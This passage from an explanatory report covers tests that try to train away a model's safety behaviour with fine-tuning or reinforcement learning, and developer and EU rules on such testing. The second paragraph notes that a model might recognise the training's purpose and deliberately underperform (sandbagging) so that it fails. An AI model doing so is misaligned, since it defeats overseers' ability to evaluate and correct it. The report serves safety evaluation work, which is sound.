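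The judge can also score a broken model as dangerous. Murphy and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model that scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests, which looked like their most successful result. When they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that its answers were much worse. Testers can reduce this problem by checking the model's ordinary abilities at each point and reading a sample of its answers.

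A failed attempt to train away a model's alignment shows only that the alignment withstood the methods and effort the testers used, as outside tests of tamper-resistant defences have shown. A capable model might also recognise the purpose of the training and behave in ways that keep it from working. When a model deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging), auditors have found that further training can often recover the hidden ability. But RL alone may fail, as it did with some of Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models.

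### What developers and regulators require

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets risk levels by what a model can do. In describing its preparations for critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI says a model reaches the "Critical" level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A model with these capabilities is therefore "Critical" even if it refuses most harmful requests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "Critical" capability and had expanded its testing of safeguards.

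In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI says that a rigorous risk assessment for open-weight models should cover a reasonable range of ways someone could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss was a test of this kind.

The most detailed public rules are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign it agree to use safety measures that are robust enough under attack, and to test them under such attacks. Fine-tuning is one of the two attacks it gives as examples. The chapter applies to the most advanced models, so it probably doesn't cover most of the small models in the harmful RL experiments.

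They also agree to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and to minimise the risk of sandbagging. The code lists fine-tuning as one way to do this. Testers should have suitable access to the model, which can include its activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests that at least 20 working days is enough to assess most risks.

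The code also requires a company to update its safety report if further training materially undermines its case that a model's risks are acceptable. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. These requirements are narrower than Microsoft's advice to test after every adaptation, and they do not bind a third party who retrains downloaded weights.

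Like the UK institute's tests, the code separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. It lists offensive cyber skills as a capability and conflict with human values as a propensity. Another list, which includes release strategy and human oversight, covers how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards. Harmful RL mainly tests this.

However, the code doesn't specify how much training a test should include, which methods it should use or what failure rate is acceptable. It is more precise about the theft of model weights, where it describes one kind of attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. A similar description of the people who might retrain a model would make companies' fine-tuning tests easier to compare.

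Signing the code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code. It also says that the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, for instance by demanding access to a model or ordering its recall. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and says that xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models are used in many of the harmful RL experiments, are not on the list.
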